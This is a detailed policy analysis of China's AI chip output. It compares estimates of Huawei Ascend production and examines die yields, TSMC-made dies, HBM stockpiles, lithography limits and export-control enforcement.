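Outsiders can't measure yield directly, and most published figures come from banks or anonymous sources. CSIS's sources put the yield of the 910B die at 20 per cent in early 2025. According to TrendForce, the *Financial Times* had reported a yield of nearly 40 per cent for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. CSIS's sources said this was wrong, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked at reduced performance. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that put the yield of Cambricon's largest dies, also made at SMIC, at roughly 20 per cent.

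One way to check such claims is to look at other chips made with the same process. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies without any is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Under this formula, yield falls quickly as dies get larger. Epoch AI assumes a 70 per cent yield for the Kirin 9020, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the yield of the 910B die would be about 18 per cent, close to what CSIS's sources said. A yield of 40 per cent would imply 83 per cent for the phone processor, well above CSIS's range of 50 to 70 per cent for SMIC's phone chips.

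The check is useful but not decisive, because Huawei can switch off a faulty section of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip. Published photographs of the silicon, described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, show that the 910B has fewer processing cores than the original Ascend 910 that TSMC made. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks limits on yield or capacity are the likely reason. Either Huawei had to leave some cores inactive because of defects, or it chose a smaller die to get more chips from each wafer.

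A yield figure for one chip also can't be reused for the next without adjustment. According to Epoch AI, Huawei replaced the 910C's two large dies with two of about 400 square millimetres in the Ascend 950, probably to improve yield. At the same defect density, about 35 per cent of the smaller dies would work, giving about 50 working dies per wafer instead of 14. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

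Intelligence agencies might be able to make better estimates. An engineer at the plant or an intercepted production report could reveal the yield of a particular chip in a particular month. CSIS says that declassified CIA documents show that the agencies did a lot of work on export control during the Cold War, and that this capability has since declined. Secret sources can also be wrong. An engineer may know about only one production line, or may count a slow die as a good one, which is the same confusion CSIS suspected in the newspaper report.

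### Foreign dies and smuggled memory

The die in a Huawei chip may have been made outside China. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to identify their components, found TSMC dies in Huawei's 910C, along with older HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* also reports parts from these three companies.

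Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million such dies for Huawei's shell companies, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives 2.9 million. If a quarter were lost in packaging, those dies would be enough for 750,000 or about 1.1 million 910Cs, respectively, without any wafers from SMIC. A count of Huawei's finished chips can therefore greatly overstate what Chinese plants made. A teardown can prove that some chips have foreign parts, but it can't show how many do, because engineers take apart only a few.

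Smuggled memory is even harder to count. CoAsia and Faraday, two companies that distribute Samsung products, allegedly sold restricted HBM to China, and both publish their revenue every month. Epoch AI treats revenue above their normal level as HBM sales and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price, $100 million of extra revenue would imply enough memory for about 52,000 910Cs before packaging losses. At twice the price, it would imply enough for about 26,000. The extra revenue could also have come from something else, and Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

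### What BIS can make companies tell it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can get some information that private analysts can't, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets it send compulsory surveys to companies. A company can't refuse to answer because it has a confidentiality agreement with a customer. Under its regulations, BIS can subpoena a company that doesn't answer, and the government can then ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Wilful refusal can lead to a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

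These surveys can be large. A 2025 Federal Register notice estimated that 28,000 businesses would respond and that each would need 8 to 14 hours. Another 2025 notice in the Federal Register lists production, supply chains, investment and export controls among the usual subjects. In the rule that set out the procedure, BIS said that it could survey a supplier several transactions removed from the product under study, such as a supplier of raw materials (Federal Register, 2015). By surveying American toolmakers and their suppliers, BIS could therefore learn a good deal about which machines and parts went to which Chinese plants.

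These surveys are meant to study American industry, however, and their scope has to fit that purpose. *BIS Microelectronics Assessments*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes two chip surveys. One covers the US chip industry, and BIS has continued it with a focus on materials and equipment. The other covers the use of older types of Chinese chips in important US industries. BIS could probably ask toolmakers about their Chinese customers as part of the first survey, but a survey meant only to count Huawei's chips would be harder to justify.

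BIS can exempt companies with no physical presence in the United States from its surveys, and an American court would find it very hard to obtain SMIC's production records from Shanghai. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker with an American office isn't exempt, so BIS may be able to learn something from foreign suppliers too. BIS has to keep the answers confidential unless the head of the bureau decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so outsiders might never see the survey data behind an estimate.

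### Which input matters most?

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a 10 per cent increase in wafers raises the estimate as much as a 10 per cent increase in yield. The uncertainty in the estimate therefore depends on how wrong each input could be. Estimates of dies per wafer (78 or 80) differ by less than 3 per cent, and the two packaging yields (75 and 80 per cent) differ by about 7 per cent. The reported yields for early 2025 range from 20 to 40 per cent, and the highest gives twice the output of the lowest.

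The same percentage-point gain in yield raises output more when yield is low. An improvement from 20 to 30 per cent raises output by half, while one from 50 to 60 per cent raises it by only a fifth. A change in yield can also quickly make a forecast wrong. Zafar reports that Morgan Stanley expected the yield of Huawei's AI chips to rise from 30 per cent in 2025 to 70 per cent by 2027. That would let SMIC make 2.3 times as many chips from the same wafers.

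The share of wafers that SMIC uses for AI chips could matter even more. SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. CSIS calculated that if all of them carried Ascend dies, SMIC could make 400,000 910Cs a month at a 20 per cent yield, before packaging losses. If only 5 per cent of the wafers did, the output would be 20,000. CSIS thought SMIC was unlikely to use all its 7 nm capacity this way. But the share is a business or political decision, so it can change much faster than the number of machines in the plant.

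If HBM runs out first, the estimate depends on how many stacks Huawei has, how many it puts in each chip and how many it loses in packaging. Yield and the share of wafers no longer affect the total. This is one reason two analysts can disagree strongly about SMIC and still estimate similar numbers of finished chips.

Estimates can also agree because they share sources. The Wire China found that a report Nvidia gave the US government on Huawei's capabilities used figures from CSIS, SemiAnalysis and several banks, and contained no new modelling.

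## How many AI chips does China make?

Published estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made or sold in 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million. The US Commerce Department gave the lowest figure and Nvidia the highest. Most estimates cover only Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Much of the gap comes from counting different things, but the estimators also disagree about how many of the dies in Huawei's chips came from Chinese foundries.

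### The estimates

Two Commerce Department officials gave figures in June 2025. Early that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) describes these as the kind used in AI training or smartphones. The number can't really include phone processors, because Huawei has shipped more than 100 million of its own since 2023, according to a Vietnamese news report, Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*.

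Kessler, the head of BIS, was more specific on 12 June, when he told a House subcommittee that Huawei would be able to make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and that "most or all" would go to companies in China, according to *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) also treats the number as a limit on what Huawei could make. But in a summary of the hearing by Nimitz Tech (2025), Kessler confirms that China's production was expected to reach 200,000, which is a forecast for the country rather than a limit for one company. None of the three accounts includes a calculation to support the figure.

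Kessler was asking for $303 million, the largest budget request in BIS's history. A low number suggested the controls were working, while his warning against "a false sense of security" supported the case for more money. He testified again in 2026, on the following year's budget. A Taiwanese account of that hearing, 聯合新聞網's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*, contains no new production figure, so 200,000 appears to be the latest public official estimate.

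Press reports from 2025 gave higher numbers. According to TrendForce, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei was set to deliver more than 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs that year to customers such as state telecom firms and ByteDance. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire helped design the US chip controls as a national security official and argues for keeping them.

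Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell more chips in China, gave even higher estimates. According to The Wire China, the company estimated in its 2025 report to the US government that Huawei had sold 200,000 to 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell 1 million in 2025. It also estimated that SMIC would have made more than 700,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2026, with production reaching 50,000 a month, and would be making several million of the less advanced 910B by 2027.

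The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, opposed selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Its *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares five estimates of Huawei's production, converted into the equivalent number of Nvidia's flagship B300s. IFP treats one B300 as equal to about five of Huawei's 910Cs, so the estimates work out to 200,000 to 730,000 910Cs for 2025 and 310,000 to 800,000 for 2026.

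In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million, but this match is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's 2026 total is 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, the same number that Huawei planned to ship according to Tom's Hardware.

| Published | Estimator | Estimate | What it counts | Interest |
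|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kessler, BIS | 2025: at most 200,000 | Ascend chips that Huawei can make | Runs the controls and wanted a bigger budget |
| By June 2025 | *Wall Street Journal* | 2025: over 800,000 | Deliveries of 910Bs and 910Cs | News outlet |
| 2025 | Nvidia | 2024: 200,000–450,000; 2025: 1 million | Huawei's AI chip sales | Wanted to sell in China |
| 2025 | Nvidia | End of 2026: 50,000 a month | 910Cs made by SMIC | Wanted to sell in China |
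| October 2025 | IFP | 2025: 200,000–730,000; 2026: 310,000–800,000 | Others' estimates of Huawei's production, converted here to 910Cs | Opposed Blackwell sales to China |
| December 2025 | McGuire | 2025: 400,000 or 800,000; 2026: 1 or 2 million | Assumed Huawei production, median and high cases | Wants to keep the controls |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 2025: 800,000; 2026: 1.5 million | All Ascend models, including those with foreign parts | Research institute |
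| 2026 | Huawei's plan, according to Tom's Hardware | 2026: 750,000 | Ascend 950PR only | Sells the chips |

McGuire and IFP report very different 2025 numbers from the same research firm, SemiAnalysis. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked HBM. IFP's figure is equivalent to about 730,000 910Cs, roughly what 1.5 million dies would make at two per chip, so it may not account for the HBM shortage. Alternatively, McGuire's range may be for 2026, for which IFP's SemiAnalysis figure is equivalent to 310,000 910Cs.

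### What the estimates count

Kessler described what Huawei could make, while the *Wall Street Journal* and Nvidia described deliveries or sales. A company with a stockpile can sell more in a year than it makes. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 in the same period of 2025. If the 2025 number is right, Huawei shipped 50 per cent more chips in six months than Kessler said it could make in twelve. Both figures could be right if many of those chips came from stock, or if Kessler left out chips with foreign dies.

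The shipment count also has problems. Báo Hà Tĩnh doesn't make clear who compiled it, and also lists 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China over the same six months. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share of the Chinese market fell to zero, and Kessler testified in 2026 that only small numbers of H200s had been shipped. The count may include weaker or smuggled Nvidia chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claims that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that he gave no sales figures.

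Some of the figures cover one model and others cover Huawei's whole range. Nvidia's figure of 50,000 a month is for the 910C alone, and would come to 600,000 a year if SMIC kept up that rate. The 2026 target of 750,000 is for the 950PR alone, so comparing it with Epoch AI's count of 800,000 chips of all types for 2025 would wrongly suggest that Huawei's output was about to fall. The mix of models also affects how many dies are needed. Before packaging losses, 800,000 chips need 800,000 working dies if they are all 910Bs and 1.6 million if they are all 910Cs.

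Counts of Huawei's chips also leave out those of other Chinese designers. IFP cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that the other designers together produce about half as much as Huawei. McGuire considers only one of them, Cambricon, and calculates that 300,000 of its best chips would add 12 per cent to the computing power of 800,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that Huawei had 28 per cent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia had 34 per cent. The remaining 38 per cent amounts to about 780,000 chips, though some of their suppliers are presumably foreign.

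The hardest choice is what to count as Chinese-made. Epoch AI divides its 2026 estimate by the source of the memory:

- 750,000 950PRs with a slower type of memory, which Chinese plants could supply
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled foreign HBM, a stock that smuggling in 2025 had helped to preserve
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

By this estimate, China can make 240,000 Ascends with HBM without foreign memory. Adding the 950PR brings the total with Chinese memory to up to 990,000 chips. The full 1.5 million is the relevant figure for how much computing power Chinese companies can buy from Huawei. All three figures come from the same estimate, so people who quote different ones aren't disagreeing about the facts.

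### The dies that TSMC made

The number of Huawei's processor dies that SMIC made is much harder to settle. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 until 2020, when the first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC's plants. But TSMC later made nearly 3 million dies for the 910B and 910C, which were ordered through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. McGuire dates this production to 2023 and 2024. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames TSMC for a lack of "basic due diligence".

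Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in this way during 2024. If that paid for all 3 million dies, each cost about $170. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after a teardown found a TSMC die in a Huawei product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS issued its due-diligence rule for foundries, which in IFP's view makes it harder for Huawei to do this again.

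Members of Congress still worry that Chinese companies could get AI chips through subsidiaries abroad. At the 2026 hearing, Representative Young Kim asked Kessler about Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Southeast Asia and whether foundries needed approval to make AI chips for them. Kessler replied that making advanced AI chips for a restricted company's front was already illegal and that the rules contained no loophole. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, had warned the Senate Banking Committee in June that the rules might contain one.

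RAND estimates that the TSMC dies are equivalent to about 1 million of Nvidia's H100s, which roughly matches 1.1 million finished 910Cs at 0.81 H100s each. In May 2025, RAND wrote that the dies far exceeded even the highest estimates of chip smuggling, which were in the tens of thousands. Later estimates are much higher. Feith cites one with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

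These TSMC dies could account for all the Ascends that Huawei made in 2025, without any dies from SMIC. The roughly 910,000 Ascends in Epoch AI's model for late 2024 and 2025 contain 1.52 million dies, and Huawei would have needed 1.9 million to allow for packaging losses. The lower estimate of the TSMC dies, from CSIS, is more than 2 million.

McGuire and IFP both take this possibility seriously. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C dies. IFP points out that all known teardowns had found TSMC dies and Korean memory, and that most estimates of Chinese production come from models of factory capacity. SMIC probably made at least some of the dies, because CSIS's sources gave a yield for 910B dies made there. The chips in the teardowns might also have come from an early batch.

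Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, draws a similar conclusion from Huawei's behaviour. In The Wire China, he asked why Huawei went to TSMC if it could make that many chips at home. Huawei's use of TSMC is good evidence that SMIC couldn't meet its needs in 2023 and 2024, but weaker evidence about later years. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach at least 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

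Nvidia's report described the same stockpile as 2 to 3 million AI chips and cited it as a sign of Huawei's strength. If these were dies, as in most other accounts, they would make at most 1 to 1.5 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months of their 2025 report. After they run out, Huawei's shipments should better indicate how much SMIC can make. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to depend on SMIC much more than the 910C did.

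### How much computing power is that?

McGuire's high case assumes that Huawei made 800,000 910C chips in 2025, which he describes as twice Huawei's own target. He uses this figure to allow for the possibility that most analysts' estimates are too low. He also assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips that year. On those assumptions, Huawei would have produced 5.3 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

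At a TPP of 12,800 each, Huawei's 800,000 chips have a combined TPP of 10.24 billion, so a 5.3 per cent share implies an average TPP of about 43,000 for Nvidia's chips. IFP assumes lower figures, 42,667 for the average Blackwell chip and 15,800 for an H100. With four Blackwells for every H100, the average Nvidia chip would have a TPP of about 37,300, and Huawei's share would be 6.1 per cent.

Changing the number of Huawei chips makes a bigger difference. Huawei's share would be 1.3 per cent with Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips, and 6.6 per cent with Nvidia's estimate of 1 million, even if every chip were a 910C. The estimates differ by a factor of five, but under either one Huawei produced far less computing power than Nvidia.

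The choice of estimate matters more for what Chinese companies can do. The largest AI data centre operating in late 2025, xAI's Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s according to McGuire, and an H200 has the same peak computing power as an H100. Kessler's 200,000 chips, or about 162,000 H100-equivalents, would provide a little over half of Colossus's computing power. The 800,000 in McGuire's high case would provide more than twice Colossus's computing power, at least on paper.

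IFP estimated that in 2026 Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much computing power as all US chip designers combined. Epoch AI's estimate is just under 4 per cent, but it compares Huawei only with Nvidia, while IFP's total also includes Google, Amazon, AMD and others. By IFP's figures, Huawei would produce 1.4 to 3.7 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia alone.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips to equal 880,000 H100s. That is about 3.4 per cent of IFP's total for US designers, which is above IFP's range. IFP wrote in October 2025, using estimates from before the 950PR went on sale, and SemiAnalysis expected manufacturing bottlenecks to reduce Huawei's output in 2026. The 950PR probably doesn't use HBM, so it would avoid one of those bottlenecks. That makes Epoch AI's later estimate more believable, although Feith was still giving the Senate IFP's numbers in June 2026.

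The choice of measure can shift the result by a factor of two or more. Nvidia's Blackwell chips calculate faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, and a later IFP analysis put the US lead in computing power produced in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, depending on which format it used. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its 2026 output would be about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power but 1.4 per cent in memory bandwidth, which is often the more relevant measure for running trained models.

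### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei published a three-year plan in September 2025 that scheduled the two versions of the Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028. McGuire compared the plan with Nvidia's and found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's comparison, which uses 4-bit speeds, puts the ratio at about 7 for 2026 and 17.5 for 2027.

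The Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, which makes it less powerful than its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire thinks this could mean that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips in China. But the 950 also uses much less silicon, with about 800 square millimetres of processor dies compared with 1,331 for the 910C. It delivers slightly more computing power from the same area (10 units of TPP per square millimetre, compared with 9.6), and its smaller dies should have a better yield. The 950's lower TPP is therefore weak evidence of how much total computing power Huawei can produce.

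Huawei projects that performance will double in each of the next two generations. According to Epoch AI, most of the gain would have to come from putting more silicon in each package, so it depends heavily on whether Huawei's packaging partners can maintain their yields. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would be about four years behind. Huawei plans a larger change for 2030, when the Ascend line is due to adopt LogicFolding, its method of stacking layers of processor circuits. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack processor dies in 2028.

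Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and the newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192, while a standard Nvidia rack has 72. McGuire calculates that even in his high case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. That is a ratio of about 1 to 54, but the gap in chips is smaller because Huawei's systems hold more of them. Huawei's systems would contain about 6.8 million chips and Nvidia's about 21.6 million, a ratio of roughly 1 to 3. Nvidia's chips would still be much more powerful. Epoch AI also says that Huawei hasn't published the network figures needed to judge how well its largest systems work.

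In September 2026 Huawei brought part of the plan forward. It now plans to release the 960 in two versions, the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). McGuire had expected the 960 to be Huawei's first chip to beat Nvidia's H200, in late 2027. If the 960DT performs as Huawei originally said the 960 would, Huawei will beat the H200 about nine months earlier than he expected.

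But a launch date doesn't show how many chips Huawei can deliver. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. Xu also said that Huawei had no plans to export AI chips on a large scale, because it couldn't yet supply all its customers in China.

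## What limits Chinese production?

Huawei said in September 2026 that it couldn't make enough AI chips to meet demand. Most analysts who have modelled the industry think memory limited the number of chips in 2026, and lithography limits how good each chip can be. US officials have said much less in public, and the published accounts of Kessler's 2025 testimony don't explain which input he expected to run out.

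### How SMIC prints 7 nm chips with older machines

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and rarely falls much below 0.28. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. They hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. These "immersion" machines can therefore print lines about 40 nm wide with gaps of the same width, a pattern that repeats about every 80 nm. On a 7 nm chip, the finest wiring repeats about every 40 nm.

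Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print that wiring in a single exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export restrictions have kept them out of China.

SMIC gets around this with multi-patterning, which means making one layer in several passes. In the simplest version, the plant prints every other line, etches it, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another, it prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each and etches away the originals, leaving two lines in place of each one. Doing this twice leaves four lines for each original. The plant then needs further exposures to cut the lines to the right lengths.

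A lithography machine that has to expose a layer three times can process only a third as many wafers for that layer, and every pass also needs more deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection. The extra steps probably help explain why, according to CSIS's sources, SMIC's 7 nm plant ran short of American etching, deposition and inspection machines in 2024 while it still had Dutch lithography machines to spare.

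Multi-patterning also lowers yield, because each pass has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Even a plant that loses few dies at each pass can have a poor yield, because the losses compound. In a hypothetical case where a chip needs 30 extra passes and each ruins 1 per cent of the dies, only 74 per cent would survive (0.99³⁰), before counting any other defects. If each pass ruined 2 per cent, 55 per cent would survive.

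SMIC doesn't need ASML's newest DUV machines to make 7 nm chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that an older model, the NXT:1980, could make them, and probably more advanced chips too, if the plant ignored the cost. They also wrote that even some SMIC sites could still buy this model. China's supply of usable machines was therefore limited but could still grow.

### Progress towards 5 nm

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3. According to Epoch AI, it fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Whether N+3 counts as 5 nm depends partly on the labels used, and Epoch AI calls it a 7 nm process in one place and puts it in a "5–7 nm" class in another.

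Epoch AI expects the next process, N+4, to raise density by only about 20 per cent. Huawei will probably first use it for an AI chip in late 2028, in the Ascend 970. TSMC plans to be making 1.6 nm-class chips by then, so Epoch AI thinks TSMC's lead in density will stay at about two to one.

A 20 per cent gain could still raise output substantially. It would shrink a 400-square-millimetre die to about 333 square millimetres. At the defect density used earlier for SMIC's phone chips, a wafer would then yield about 74 working dies instead of 50. But N+4 will need more complicated patterning, and new processes usually start with more defects, so SMIC may take a while to see much of the benefit.

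### Chinese lithography machines

China is trying to replace both kinds of ASML machine. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. The machine was designed for 28 nm chips, but SMIC could use multi-patterning to make 7 nm chips with it. If it works well enough, SMIC would depend less on ASML for new machines, but it would still face the limits of DUV, because the machine uses the same light as ASML's DUV machines.

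The EUV project is more ambitious. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Besides a light source, an EUV machine needs extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses, which would absorb EUV light. It also has to hold the wafer in position to within about a nanometre while running all day. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines probably won't be ready until after 2030.

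Some Chinese analysts also see lithography as the main gap. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang says that China has expanded its capacity for mainstream chips but that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

### Why an AI chip needs HBM

A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters fill 64 gigabytes, Huawei's 910C, which reads about 3,200 gigabytes a second, can read them all about 50 times a second. The 950PR reads 1,600 gigabytes a second, so it can read them only 25 times, however fast its processor is. A chip serving many users at once can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, but it also has to read each user's own text, which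 takes up some of the bandwidth.

Ordinary memory chips sit further from the processor than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) does, and connect to it through far fewer wires. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, estimate that HBM now accounts for half the cost of producing an AI chip. Both favour tighter controls on HBM.

Slower memory does less harm when the chip is processing a user's prompt, a stage called prefill. The chip can process many tokens each time it reads the parameters from memory, so it spends more of its time calculating. Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is close to LPDDR, the type used in phones. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large volumes. In a photograph said to show the chip, the memory seems to sit too far from the processor to be HBM, which supports Epoch AI's view. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory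 industry in 2026* lists a Huawei card built on the 950PR with 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei calls the memory its own design and hasn't disclosed who makes it.

### A stockpile that is running out

Chinese firms bought most of their HBM just before US controls took effect. BIS announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks that month, more than half of the 13 million that China accumulated. The US government had been signalling the controls for nine months, according to Grunewald and Akula, so buyers had plenty of warning.

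The whole stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of 2025, while in Epoch AI's later model, Huawei uses up the last of it in 2026. The remaining memory is also too old for some newer chips. It is mostly 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, and the 950DT needs much faster 24-gigabyte stacks.

The shortage had raised AI chip prices by the autumn of 2026. According to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had increased theirs by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs made it harder to increase production. HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

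### How far CXMT has come

CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, but HBM is much harder to make. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula wrote that CXMT was producing second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first made in 2016. CXMT planned to skip a generation and make HBM3 next. Mujtaba then reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that HBM3 had been delayed to the second half of 2026.

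CXMT has since moved on to HBM3E, which brought in most of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Two people familiar with its plans told Reuters in October that only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

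Small differences in the quality of each layer compound when memory dies are stacked. If a stack has eight dies and one bad layer ruins it, a yield of 25 per cent means each layer succeeds about 84 per cent of the time. SK Hynix's 70 per cent yield would require about 96 per cent per layer. CXMT may therefore be closer to a usable process than its yield suggests, because a small improvement in each layer would raise the yield of the stack by much more.

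Making HBM also costs CXMT a lot in lost sales. Its gross margin on its main business was about 85 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, during a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory. CXMT throws away most of each wafer it moves to HBM, and it could have used those wafers to make ordinary memory that sells at a large profit. CXMT's prospectus for its July share listing doesn't include an HBM project.

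Estimates of China's HBM output for 2026 differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected 2 million stacks from CXMT. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula's best guess for China was 7 million, enough for about 600,000 chips, though they called the estimate highly uncertain. They call the units "dies", but their calculation only works if the units are finished stacks. At eight stacks per chip, and with 70 per cent of chips surviving packaging, 7 million stacks would be enough for about 610,000 chips.

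Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would make 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM is closer to the lower figure. Epoch AI models a version of the chip with four HBM stacks, so making that many at a packaging yield of 80 per cent would take 1.2 million stacks. It assumes that CXMT increases its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, and that a smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much.

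Even 240,000 now looks optimistic for 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, and that nobody had confirmed any production on XMC's HBM line. Epoch AI's model assumes a five-month lag, so wafers that CXMT starts in November or December 2026 would end up in chips sold in 2027. Huawei would have to be getting HBM3 from an earlier production run, or from a supplier it hasn't named.

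The shortage should ease after that. CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026. It is also building a DRAM plant there, which will include HBM lines and should reach volume production in 2027. Epoch AI expects CXMT to be starting production of 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

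### Foreign tools, parts and servicing

CXMT's plants depend on ASML's immersion machines and on equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. SMIC uses the same types of machine. Two Chinese companies, NAURA and Maxwell, are developing machines to assemble HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

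Chinese companies have stockpiled a great deal of foreign equipment. Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new US restrictions six months late or not at all, and Patel and colleagues say Chinese firms have used the gap to order several years' worth of machines. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of equipment, some for its own plants and some to take apart and copy. They also cite reports that the plants they believe belong to Huawei could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

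Nobody outside China has published a reliable inventory of these machines. One analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite found that CXMT probably had enough equipment to make HBM until 2026 or 2027, but would then struggle to expand production or move to newer types of HBM.

Machines aren't used up as memory is, so a plant that can't buy more can keep producing at its current level if it can maintain those it has. Lithography machines need replacement parts and regular adjustment, often by the manufacturer's own engineers. Grunewald and Akula therefore want the US to press the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China, which would gradually reduce the output of existing plants and prevent new ones. Feith, a former official who favours tighter controls, told the Senate in June 2026 that China was still getting components, servicing and support from Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

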